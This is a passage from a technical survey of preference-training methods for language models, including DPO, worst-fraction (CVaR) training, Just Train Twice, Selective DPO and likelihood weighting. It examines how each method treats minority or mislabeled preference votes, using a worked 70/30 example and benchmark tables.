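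The user vectors produce the largest improvement in the table, raising minority accuracy on DSP by 38 points. The standard reward model ranks fewer than a third of the minority's pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, because it applies the majority's preferences to people who often want the opposite. Two other methods that use information about the user scored only 31% and 34% on the same measure, so accuracy depends heavily on how a model represents its users. PAFO also has to identify each user and store their past choices, which raises much the same privacy problem as recording their group.

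## Raising the weight of badly fitted examples when groups are unknown

Researchers working on classifiers faced missing group labels years before DPO existed, and some tried giving more weight to the examples the model fitted worst. If a model serves a group badly, many of that group's examples should have high losses, so this method should give the group more weight without needing group labels. But mislabeled examples also have high losses, so they get more weight too.

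### Training on the worst-fitted fraction

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, while worst-fraction training minimizes it over only the examples with the highest losses, which make up a share $\alpha$ chosen by the designer. This average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), and *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes it as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of that size.

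The method limits the average loss of every group that makes up at least $\alpha$ of the data, including groups nobody has thought of. A group's average loss can't exceed the average over its own worst-fitted members, and if those members amount to $\alpha$ of the dataset, their average can't exceed that of the worst-fitted $\alpha$ overall. At DPO's margin of 8.5 in the 70/30 example, the worst-fitted 30% are the votes for B, with a loss of 1.20 each, so any group of 30 or more voters can average at most 1.20. This limit is exact for the B voters but loose for a mixed group, such as ten B voters and twenty A voters, who would average 0.64.

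In practice, the program looks for a threshold $\eta$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\eta \Big[\, \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\ell_i - \eta)_+ \Big],$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $(z)_+$ is $z$ if positive and zero otherwise. The best $\eta$ is the loss that separates the worst $\alpha$ from the rest. Examples above it have their weight multiplied by $1/\alpha$, and examples below it have no weight.

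Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used a smoother version of this objective. They replaced the average excess over the threshold with its root mean square, multiplied by a constant that depends on the size of the smallest group they wanted to protect. An example's multiplier then grows with how far its loss exceeds $\eta$. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, prove that this smoother objective is never smaller than CVaR, so it also bounds every group's loss, though less tightly.

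With $\alpha$ at 30%, worst-fraction training gives the 70/30 pair a margin of zero. When the margin is positive, the worst 30 votes are the votes for B, which push it down, and when it is negative, they are all votes for A, which push it up. The smoother version also gives zero if the designer sets the smallest group to 30%. Because the calculation uses only the losses, the result is the same whether the 30 people who chose B firmly prefer it or misclicked.

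Any fraction up to 60% has the same effect here, because the B votes make up at least half of the worst-fitted set. At 80%, that set contains 30 B votes and 50 A votes, and the margin is 5.1. A given fraction protects smaller minorities less. If the votes split 95 to 5 and $\alpha$ is 30%, the margin is 16, compared with 29 under DPO.

In a full dataset, the worst 30% is taken from the votes on all pairs, so the outcome for one pair depends on the others. Suppose harder pairs keep the threshold at a loss of 1.0. At DPO's margin of 8.5, the loss is above the threshold for the B votes and below it for the A votes, so training lowers the margin until the B votes' loss falls to 1.0, at a margin of 5.4. If the threshold were above 1.20, this pair would have no influence on training.

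### Minorities that shrink over time

Hashimoto and colleagues were mainly worried about systems that retrain on data from their own users. People tend to leave when a system works badly for them, so the next version trains on fewer examples from them and works even worse for them.

In one of their examples, a system outputs a single number. One group of users wants −1 and an equally large group wants +1, and each user's loss is the squared distance from the output. A share $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of each group stays for the next round, and the same number of new users joins each group. Minimizing the average loss gives an output of 0, so everyone has a loss of 1 and the groups stay equal. But if chance makes the split 51 to 49 in favor of the +1 group, the output moves to 0.02. The larger group's loss falls to 0.96 and the smaller group's rises to 1.04, so a larger share of the smaller group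 leaves. While the imbalance is small, it grows by about 10% a round.

In a simulation with two groups of 1,000 users and a simple classifier, one group had almost no users left after 500 rounds of ordinary training. The robust version kept accuracy for the minority at about 80%.

The researchers also tested the idea on people using a keyboard with autocomplete. They trained language models on mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, then asked 1,000 crowd workers to retype ten tweets each and say whether they would keep using the system. They used the answers to simulate how the user base would change. For the minority dialect, the robust models raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, while the majority did slightly worse. However, the workers represented a dialect group only by retyping its tweets, and the researchers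 didn't observe real users leaving. The workers' comments also suggested that they cared more about autocomplete for slang than for common words, a preference the training loss didn't measure.

The same could happen to a chatbot that learns from its users' votes. If 10 of the 30 people who prefer B stopped voting, DPO's margin would rise from 8.5 to 12.5, giving the other 20 more reason to leave.

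### Just Train Twice

Worst-fraction training recomputes the worst-fitted set throughout training, whereas *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) fixes the set in advance. It trains an ordinary model briefly and lists the training examples that the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on a dataset that includes several copies of each listed example and one of every other, which multiplies each listed example's weight by its number of copies.

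They tested the method on four classification tasks in which a shortcut works for most examples. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A model can score well by relying on the background, but it then fails when a waterbird is on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify how two sentences relate, and in CivilComments, it is to classify whether an online comment is toxic. The table gives each method's accuracy, in percent, on the group where it did worst.

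| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Worst-fraction training | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Worst-group training with labels | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Just Train Twice closes about three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and training with group labels. It also lowers average accuracy on every task, by 1.5 to 7.6 points compared with ordinary training.

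Its advantage over worst-fraction training seems to come from keeping the error set fixed. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up 19% of the fixed error set, while their share of the worst-fitted fraction varied between 1% and 10% during training. When Liu and colleagues updated the error set every 10 epochs (passes through the data), worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50 epochs.

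Even so, most of the examples that gained weight did not belong to the worst group. On MultiNLI, only 2% of the error set did. On CivilComments, nearly all comments in the error set had the less common label, toxic. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common there as in the full data, whichever religion, race or gender they mentioned. This would explain why balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well on CivilComments as worst-group training with group labels.

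One could apply the method to preference pairs by training with DPO, listing the pairs with negative margins, and multiplying their weight in a second run. In the 70/30 example, these pairs are the 30 votes for B. A multiplier of 5 makes them count as 150 against 70, so the second model favors B with an implied probability of 68% and a margin of −7.6. If the starting model was equally likely to write A or B, the trained one writes B about 2,000 times for every A. Any multiplier above 7/3 reverses the majority, even if the 30 votes were misclicks.

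This reversal does not occur in Waterbirds. The examples that gain weight there have correct labels, and a better model can classify all four combinations of bird and background correctly, whereas no single margin can fit both of the two camps.

The error set would probably also be large. Wang and colleagues' reward models scored roughly a quarter of the pairs in Anthropic's data negatively. If the error set held a quarter of the pairs, a multiplier of 5 would give it 62.5% of the total weight at the start of the second run.

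### Group labels in the validation data

Just Train Twice uses no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues used them to choose its settings. They trained many versions, measured each one's worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, and kept the best. They ended up with multipliers of 100 for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA and 6 for the two language tasks. Multiplying minority votes by 50 would reverse the preference on every pair where more than 2% of voters disagreed with the majority.

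When the team chose settings by average accuracy instead, the method's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both of the lower figures are below those of an ordinary model tuned with group labels. Worst-fraction training also fell, to 62.0% and 36.1%. Choosing settings this way tends to lead to weaker regularization and longer training, which both hurt accuracy on the small groups.

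However, the method doesn't need many labels. With 119 labeled validation examples, a tenth of the original set, Waterbirds accuracy held at 86.9%, and it fell to 76.0% only when the team halved that number. A developer might be able to get group labels for a few hundred preference pairs even if labeling the whole dataset is impractical, but someone would still have to decide in advance which groups to label.

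Theory doesn't help much with choosing the settings either. The guarantee for worst-fraction training suggests setting $\alpha$ to the size of the smallest group, which in CelebA is about 0.8% of the data under the grouping used in *DORO*. In experiments on CelebA, Zhai and colleagues got the best worst-group accuracy from their outlier-resistant versions of this training with $\alpha$ at 25%.

### High losses from mistaken labels

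Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged that examples planted by an adversary can resemble a minority group, and left open whether any method could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers. Ordinary mistakes can cause trouble even without an adversary. If everyone prefers A on every pair in a dataset but 5% of the votes are misclicks, training on the worst-fitted 10% gives misclicks and genuine votes equal influence, because each makes up half of that set. Every margin then settles at zero, so the model learns no preference even though everyone agrees.

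*DORO* measured the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On the original data, both CVaR and the smoother version were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated from epoch to epoch. The researchers then removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses, retrained the model, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. Both robust methods became stable and accurate. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training barely suffered but the robust methods deteriorated badly. The label-flipping test is good evidence that mistakes do harm, but the removal test is weaker evidence because nobody established that the 1,000 examples were mistakes.

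The proposed remedy discards the worst-fitted share $\epsilon$ of each batch as presumed outliers, then trains on the worst-fitted share $\alpha$ of the rest. This raised the worst-group accuracy of CVaR training from 66.4% to 72.2% on CelebA, and from 63.9%, slightly below ordinary training, to 68.0% on CivilComments. But the researchers used group labels to choose $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$, and could not find a satisfactory way to select a model without them.

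The 70/30 example shows how much depends on $\epsilon$. The table keeps $\alpha$ at 30%.

| Share discarded | Margin of A over B | Implied probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 17% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 0.58 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| 30% | grows without limit | approaches 1 |

Once the discarded share passes about 23%, the B camp does worse than under DPO. The right setting depends on how many of the 30 votes are mistakes, which can't be determined from the losses. On CelebA, the best $\epsilon$ was 0.5%, and the team guessed that this was close to the dataset's real error rate. The error rate is harder to guess for preference data with more disagreement.

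Researchers are still working on how to raise the weight of badly fitted groups while resisting outliers. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) combines the two in models that predict how long people survive. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) argue that CVaR and related objectives can amplify outliers and are a poor basis for resisting them. They prove that the error of their alternative stays within a multiple of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ when an adversary corrupts a share $\epsilon$ of the data. The proof covers models that apply a simple function to a weighted sum of the inputs. For these models, the objective reduces to the average loss plus a penalty on large coefficients, so it does not serve the original purpose of giving badly fitted groups extra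 weight.

### Weights that fade in large networks

A separate objection is that the effect of weighting can fade during training, even when every label is correct. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs while weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed how often the networks answered "dog" early in training, but this effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 epochs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test image, about the same as the 78% among identically weighted networks with different random seeds.

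The reason is easiest to see with a squared loss, such as the one in IPO. If $\beta$ is 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5 for every pair. Multiplying a pair's loss by 5 makes its gradient five times as large but doesn't change the target. A network large enough to reach every target at once ends up with zero loss on every pair, whatever the weights.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, turned this into a theorem that also covers weights that change during training. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training.) For a linear model with parameters $\theta$, each step is

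$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma \sum_i q_i\,\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)\,x_i ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size, $q_i$ the weight of example $i$, $x_i$ its input, $y_i$ its target and $f(x_i)$ the model's prediction. Every step adds some combination of the inputs to $\theta$. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits all the examples exactly, so the weights affect the route but not the destination. The researchers checked this on six images of handwritten digits, where ordinary training, inverse-size weighting and worst-group training all ended at the same parameters. They then extended the result to very wide neural networks.

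When each pair has a single vote, no finite margin between the two responses minimizes DPO's logistic loss, so the parameters keep growing. In linear models, their direction still approaches the same limit however the examples are weighted. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyzed this behavior for both fixed and learned weights in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

In the 70/30 example the weights don't fade, because no margin can fit votes for both A and B on the same pair. But real datasets usually have one vote per prompt. If a hundred similar prompts had 70 votes for one kind of response and 30 for another, a large network could memorize them all with enough training, and the multipliers would then stop mattering.

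When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model that usually needs three or four epochs, the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to lose their influence. Preference training rarely lasts that long. Imai and colleagues, for instance, made a single pass through their data. Stopping early therefore preserves much of the weights' effect, but that effect then depends on the length of training, so a developer who doubled the number of epochs would also weaken it.

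Regularization also helps. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. According to the 2022 theorem, the penalty must be strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse, or the result will be close to ordinary training. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues chose an L2 penalty for *Just Train Twice* on Waterbirds that was 10,000 times as strong as the one they chose for ordinary training.

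The theorem assumes linear or extremely wide networks and very long training, so it may not describe language models closely. But Zhai and colleagues cite large comparisons on real tasks in which reweighting methods seldom beat ordinary training, even with early stopping.

Changing the loss is another option. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) lists a method called importance tempering. The 2022 paper discusses losses that shrink as a power of the margin instead of exponentially, which make the final linear classifier depend on the weights. The Gamma version of MixDPO has a loss of this kind. With its starting values, the loss falls in proportion to $1/m^2$ at large margins, so the effect of explicit multipliers might last longer than in DPO. Imai and colleagues did not try combining multipliers with this loss.

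### Recent results, and the step to preference data

Later work on classifiers has improved worst-group accuracy mostly by making better use of a small amount of data with group labels. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) train most of a network without group labels, then retrain only its last layer on separate examples that have them. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) split the training data in half according to how clearly the model separates each example's class from the alternatives, and encourage the model to learn features that work in both halves. They then use validation data with group labels to fit the last layer and choose the final model. Average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, up from 83.9% for earlier methods with the same access to labels.

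This dependence on group labels is common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, uses them to select the final version of every method it compares, including those designed to work without them. An experiment in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) suggests that using labels for selection may not be enough. One variant combined the average loss with a soft maximum over individual examples and had no group term. Even after the researchers chose its settings by worst-group accuracy, it scored 89.9% on average and 18.5% on the worst group.

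A worst-group score is noisy when the labeled set is small. In *ShakyPrepend* (2026), tuning for the worst group worked with 26,000 training points, but with 260 it sometimes produced a higher worst-group loss than tuning for the overall loss. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that with eight groups, tuning for ordinary accuracy gave slightly better worst-group accuracy than tuning for the worst group. Tuning for the average over the three worst groups was more reliable. Dividing preference data by country, age and education would quickly create the same problem.

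The closest applications to preference data still use groups. *TPO* (2026) makes DPO robust to uncertainty about the labels, the prompts and the mix of groups. Its target margin shrinks as uncertainty about a group's labels grows, much as in DPO-PRO, but the method needs to know which group each pair comes from. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) cites the 2018 work on unknown groups as motivation, but it scores each response relative to others judged by the same preference group and does not reweight the examples.

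*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked majority and minority preferences while training two small language models with DPO and found that DPO struggled to learn the minority ones. PRISM would be a reasonable dataset for testing whether worst-fraction training or Just Train Twice does better. Researchers could hide its demographic labels during training, use a few hundred of them for tuning, and measure the model's accuracy for each group on held-out votes. A second run with some of the votes deliberately flipped would show how much of the extra weight goes to mistakes.

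## Weighting by difficulty: hand-set rules that point in opposite directions

Just Train Twice multiplies the weight of the examples that an earlier model gets wrong. For preference data, Gao and colleagues instead recommend deleting the pairs that a model trained on other data gets most wrong, a method they call Selective DPO. Other researchers delete the easy pairs and keep the hard ones. Either way, the designer decides by hand whether to favor easy or hard pairs and where to set the cutoff.

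### Six reference models and a cut-off

Selective DPO is based on the finding that models learn preference pairs in much the same order. For each of 300 test pairs, Gao and colleagues measured the training step after which a model's implied probability for the choice recorded in the data stayed above about 60%. They did this in 40 runs, using four models and ten subsets of the data for each model. Pairs learned late in one run were mostly learned late in the others.

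Tracking every step takes a lot of compute, so the method uses validation loss instead, which correlated at about 0.93 with the learning order. It splits the dataset in half at random, trains a model with DPO on each half, and computes each model's loss on the other half. Repeating this for three random splits gives six reference models and three losses per pair. The method averages these losses, keeps the pairs with the lowest averages, and trains a fresh copy of the model on them from easy to hard. Each pair's multiplier is thus 1 or 0. The order seems to matter little, since shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well.

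The main experiments trained two models on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on 805 prompts. A length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard is a similar test with different prompts, and GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems.

| Score (%) | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO |
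|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 12.5 | 28.9 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1 | 27.1 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 24.1 |
| GSM8K | 30.4 | 14.5 | 54.8 | 48.8 |

The paper's headline gain of 9 to 16 points is in raw win rate. The gain is 7 to 12 points with length control, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favor longer responses.

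They chose to keep half the data based on win rates on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts, judged by a reward model, and they suggest using AlpacaEval 2 to tune the cut-off in practice. Part of the AlpacaEval gain may therefore reflect a cut-off that suits AlpacaEval. The Arena-Hard gains of 7 and 8 points are more convincing because those prompts apparently were not used to choose the cut-off.

Tuning Selective DPO's cut-off to a chat benchmark hurt its math scores. On GSM8K, which was not used to set the cut-off, it scored below DPO with all four models tested, though for Gemma 2 9B the difference was under a point. Mistral's score fell sharply, and the team gives two reasons: the cut-off removes many math questions, and the trained model often gives a correct answer in a conversational format that the scoring program rejects. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's score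 by 14 points, to 28.6%.

### A cut-off that moves with the model

The best cut-off also depends on the model's size. Gao and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on a smaller dataset of 7,000 pairs and fitted a parabola to the win rates from ten runs per size. The curve peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. They conclude that difficult pairs exceed a small model's capacity and that larger models can learn from more of them. If the trend continued, a model with roughly 70 billion parameters would do best with the whole dataset. Three points from one model family can't establish that, but they suggest that a cut-off tuned on a small model would discard data useful to a larger one.

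Size is probably a rough stand-in for capability. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models write ten answers to each prompt and treated a prompt as hard if a reward model gave the answers a low average score. They then trained each model with DPO on pairs of its own best and worst answers. Tulu 3 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.2% when trained on the hardest quarter of the prompts, against 29.5% when trained on an equal number of easier ones. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a stronger model of the same size, scored 34.3% and 34.8% respectively.

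For Tulu, keeping only the easiest 30% of prompts raised the win rate from 34.4% to 38.9%. This supports deleting hard prompts, although Xiao and colleagues also propose using AlpacaEval 2 to choose how many to delete. They tried improving the preferred responses to hard prompts, first by picking them from 20 samples instead of five and then by taking them from a 70-billion-parameter model, but neither change improved on ordinary training.

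### The label-flipping test

A pair can have a high validation loss because its label is wrong. To test this explanation, Gao and colleagues sorted the smaller dataset by difficulty and swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the hardest 40%. If most of those labels had been wrong, performance should have improved. It still fell once training reached the difficult pairs, so they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. The drop also persisted when they changed the learning rate or mixed random pairs into every batch to keep the model from forgetting the easy ones.

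Flipping every label can rule out that most of the hardest pairs are mislabeled, but it would miss a sizable minority of errors. If a quarter of those pairs are mislabeled, flipping them all corrects that quarter and corrupts the rest, so the error rate rises from 25% to 75%. The team also ran the test on the cleaner of its two datasets. Difficult pairs did more harm on the other, UltraFeedback, where earlier work had already found mislabeled examples.

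Flipping only the UltraFeedback labels that a reward model flagged as suspicious gives better evidence. It raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. Selective DPO gained far more, so correcting the errors that this reward model could find doesn't account for most of Selective DPO's advantage.

Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, the team found correctly labeled pairs with demanding tasks, including the addition problem described earlier and a translation from Japanese into Filipino. Two of the three hardest pairs looked mislabeled. The three easiest pairs all had rejected replies in a babyish voice, full of giggles and bouncing, while one of the hardest had a similar gushing reply marked as preferred. Its prompt is a simple question about World Cup tickets, so the pair is probably difficult because it contradicts the pattern in the rest of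 the data. A user who sincerely liked playful answers would produce the same kind of pair.

### Keeping what Selective DPO deletes

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep only the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap, which is $\beta$ times the margin. They measure the gap with a model that has already been preference-trained and use the selected pairs to train a different model. The choice of measuring model made little difference in their tests. Three alternatives led to reward models with overall scores between 0.749 and 0.759 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model ranks the better response higher.

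Their argument concerns pairs with a gap near zero, where the model is most uncertain and DPO pushes harder than on pairs with a large positive gap. DPO pushes even harder on pairs with negative gaps, but the argument excludes these gaps as undesirable signs of a reversed preference. The selection rule, however, sorts by the signed gap, so out of three pairs with gaps of 3, 0 and −3, it takes the one with −3 first.

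If the measuring model contradicts more than 10% of the labels, the rule selects only pairs with negative gaps and leaves out the uncertain ones. Qi and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but it may well be usual, since Wang's reward models contradicted about a quarter of Anthropic's labels.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO training of Tulu 3 8B.

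| Dataset | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random 10% | Selective DPO, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 18.7 |

Selecting for small gaps beat random selection on every dataset, but only by about a point, and a win rate near 18% on 805 prompts has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. For reward models, the selected tenth beat the full dataset on 11 of 20 RewardBench scores, but on reasoning it did worse than the full dataset all four times and worse than a random tenth three times. Qi and colleagues recommend keeping 10 to 15% of the data because RewardBench scores were highest in that range, so they again used the test to set the cut-off.

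The Selective DPO column isn't a fair test of that method. Gao and colleagues kept half of UltraFeedback and warn that keeping too little of the data leaves only the simplest pairs. Qi and colleagues also describe Selective DPO as favoring large margins and low reward-model uncertainty, but the original method has no uncertainty term.

### How far the methods contradict each other

The two rules contradict each other on which pairs to keep. DPO's loss always rises as the signed gap falls, so the pairs with the smallest gaps have the highest losses. If the same model were used to compute both, the half that Selective DPO keeps and the tenth that Qi and colleagues keep would have no pairs in common.

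In practice, the two methods measure difficulty with different models. Selective DPO's reference models are trained on the same dataset and learn its tendencies, which an outside model may not share. For instance, if a dataset's labels consistently favor bullet points, those pairs will be easy for the reference models, but an outside model that favors plain prose will give them negative gaps. Each method could then gain by selecting different useful pairs. However, both papers report that pairs difficult for one model tend to be difficult for others, which weakens this explanation.

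The results are also hard to reconcile. If the most difficult pairs damage training, a dataset of only those pairs should do much worse than a random sample, yet for Tulu 3 8B it did slightly better. Tulu may have been capable enough to learn from them, or the outside model may have selected different pairs. The evidence for deleting difficult pairs is stronger for models like Mistral 7B, because the gains are several times larger and extend to Arena-Hard. Settling this would require comparing equal numbers of easy, medium and hard pairs from one dataset, with one model measuring their difficulty.

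*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* comes close to such a test but defines difficulty differently. It sorts UltraFeedback by the gap between the two responses' ratings and trains Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs from each third. DPO did best with the widest gaps and worst with the narrowest. This is at most indirect support for Selective DPO, because Gao and colleagues found that rating gaps from GPT-4 varied little between their easy, medium and difficult pairs. A narrow rating gap suggests an ambiguous pair, which need not have a high validation loss.

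The paper also offers an alternative to deleting hard pairs or training on them with DPO. It classes 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with a rating gap below 0.5 as difficult and applies supervised fine-tuning to them, which raises the probability of the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. On AlpacaEval 2, adding this stage worked better than leaving the pairs out.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Plug-and-Play Training Framework for Preference Optimization*, favor hard questions, but their task makes this much safer. They train on math problems, so an answer key settles which response is better. The model answers each question 16 times, and a pair for that question gets the multiplier

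$$w = \begin{cases} 1 + \dfrac{e}{16} & \text{if } c = 0, \\[2mm] 1 + \dfrac{e}{16\,c} & \text{if } c > 0, \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the number of correct answers and $e$ the number of wrong ones. (The published formula also has a strength setting, which they set to 1, and a tiny constant in the denominator.) The multiplier is 2 for a question that the model always gets wrong, 1.19 if it gets four answers right, and 1.06 if it gets eight right. Only questions that the model nearly always fails gain much weight.

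They also put $w$ inside the sigmoid, where it multiplies $\beta$ instead of the loss. The weight becomes $w\beta\,\sigma(-w\beta m)$, which starts higher than DPO's but falls faster as the margin grows. With $w$ at 2 and $\beta$ at 0.1, a "hard" pair has twice the usual weight at a margin of zero but less than usual beyond a margin of about 8.8.

On 500 test problems, adding the weights raised the score in eight of 12 comparisons and lowered it in two. The largest gain was 2 points, about one standard error. Ma and colleagues say the approach may not suit Llama 3 8B Instruct. That model often gave no correct answer in 16 attempts, so training used textbook solutions in an unfamiliar style instead. This fits the claim that some questions are too hard for some models, even though the two methods weight hard questions in opposite ways.

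| Study | What counts as hard | What measures it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | High validation loss | Models trained on the other half of the data | Delete |
| Xiao and colleagues | Low average reward for the model's answers | A separate reward model | Delete |
| *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* | Narrow gap between ratings | The language models that rated the responses | Fine-tune on the preferred response |
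| Qi and colleagues | Lowest signed reward gap | A separate aligned model | Keep only these |
| Ma and colleagues | Many wrong answers | The model itself and an answer key | Multiply by up to 2 |

### The 70/30 example: unanimous either way

Suppose each random half of the hundred votes also splits 70/30, and the reference models reach DPO's margin of 8.5. The votes for B then have the higher validation loss, so Selective DPO deletes them first if its cut-off applies to these hundred votes alone. The table uses Selective DPO's best shares for the three Qwen models and its setting for UltraFeedback. It also uses the 10% that Qi and colleagues keep, assuming that their measuring model leans towards A.

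| Rule | A votes left | B votes left | Margin of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all votes | 70 | 30 | 8.5 |
| Selective DPO, keep 81% | 70 | 11 | 18.5 |
| Selective DPO, keep 71% | 70 | 1 | 42.5 |
| Selective DPO, keep 64% | 64 | 0 | rises without limit |
| Selective DPO, keep 50% | 50 | 0 | rises without limit |
| Smallest gaps, keep 10% | 0 | 10 | falls without limit |

Given the same hundred votes, one method trains only on votes for A and the other only on votes for B. The second result depends on which option the measuring model favors, so it doesn't show that the rule protects minorities. If that model favored B, the rule would keep ten votes for A.

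In a full dataset, the cut-off also depends on the other pairs, but keeping only half the data is still severe. A loss below 0.69 means that the model ranks a pair the same way as the annotator. If the reference models' rankings match the annotators' on more than half of the held-out pairs, the easiest half contains only matching pairs. Selective DPO then deletes every vote that differs from the reference models' ranking, along with some that match it.

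The fine-tuning method in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* is better for the minority. If all hundred voters rated A and B less than half a point apart, the model would train on 70 copies of A and 30 of B. Ignoring any difference in length, the best-fitting model would produce A and B in a 7:3 ratio, matching the votes.

### Whose preferences disappear

None of these papers checks whose preferences its rule removes, and most of the datasets would not have allowed it because their preference labels did not come from people. Language models supplied the ratings behind both datasets in the Selective DPO study, Xiao's team used a reward model, and Ma's team used an answer key.

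Qi and colleagues used human preferences from SHP and, in an extra test, from Anthropic's HH dataset. They examined how long the selected responses were and how much their selection overlapped with other methods' selections. In their ethics statement, they warn that the model used for measurement may be biased and recommend auditing the data, but the paper doesn't include an audit by annotator or group.

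None of the easiest example pairs in the Selective DPO study involved a language other than English, while the translation into Filipino ranked near the 60th percentile of difficulty, so a 50% cut-off would exclude it. With three pairs per difficulty level, this is only weak evidence. But if the pattern holds generally, the method would discard much of what it could learn from people who write in less common languages, even when their labels are correct and undisputed.

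Tuning the cut-off can make the loss of dissenting views worse. A developer who picks the cut-off with the highest win rate is choosing which preference pairs to delete based on one judge's preferences. If the judge prefers the same responses as the majority, deleting the pairs that dissent will usually raise the score. The developer then sees a better model trained on less data and can't tell from the benchmark that a viewpoint is missing. Running the filter on PRISM and counting the deleted pairs by group would at least show whether the deletions fall evenly.

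### Weighting by likelihood and by shared text

Other hand-set rules depend on the responses themselves. *WPO* (2024) gives more weight to a pair if the current model is likely to generate its responses. DPO usually trains on text from other sources, and this weighting is meant to imitate training on the model's own output. The weight is a length-normalized probability, roughly the average probability per token, so long responses don't get low weights just because they are long.

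*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this weight a reasonable heuristic but not a proper correction. If the starting model wrote the responses, the correct weight is a response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the starting model. On the first step the two models are identical, so every pair should count equally, but WPO already gives less weight to responses that are unlikely under the starting model.

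In the 70/30 example, WPO gives all hundred votes the same multiplier because every vote concerns the same two responses, so the margin still settles at 8.5. But a minority can lose influence when weights differ between pairs. If the model rarely writes religious replies, every comparison containing one gets less weight, including the votes that favor the religious reply.

WPO did well in the Selective DPO study, with Arena-Hard scores of 16.7% and 23.1%, nearly matching Selective DPO without deleting any pairs. The advantage may not carry over to other tasks. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) trained a speech model on real recordings and measured how many words a transcription program got wrong. The error rate was 4.8% with WPO and 4.6% with DPO. When $\beta$ was cut from 0.1 to 0.01, the rates rose to 26% and 30%, respectively.

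The same study also uses a rule that gives the most weight to target recordings with middling scores. The rule scores each recording from 0 to 1 by its likelihood under the model relative to that of the model's own output, then multiplies the loss by $4s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the score. The weight is highest at a score of one half and zero at scores of 0 and 1.

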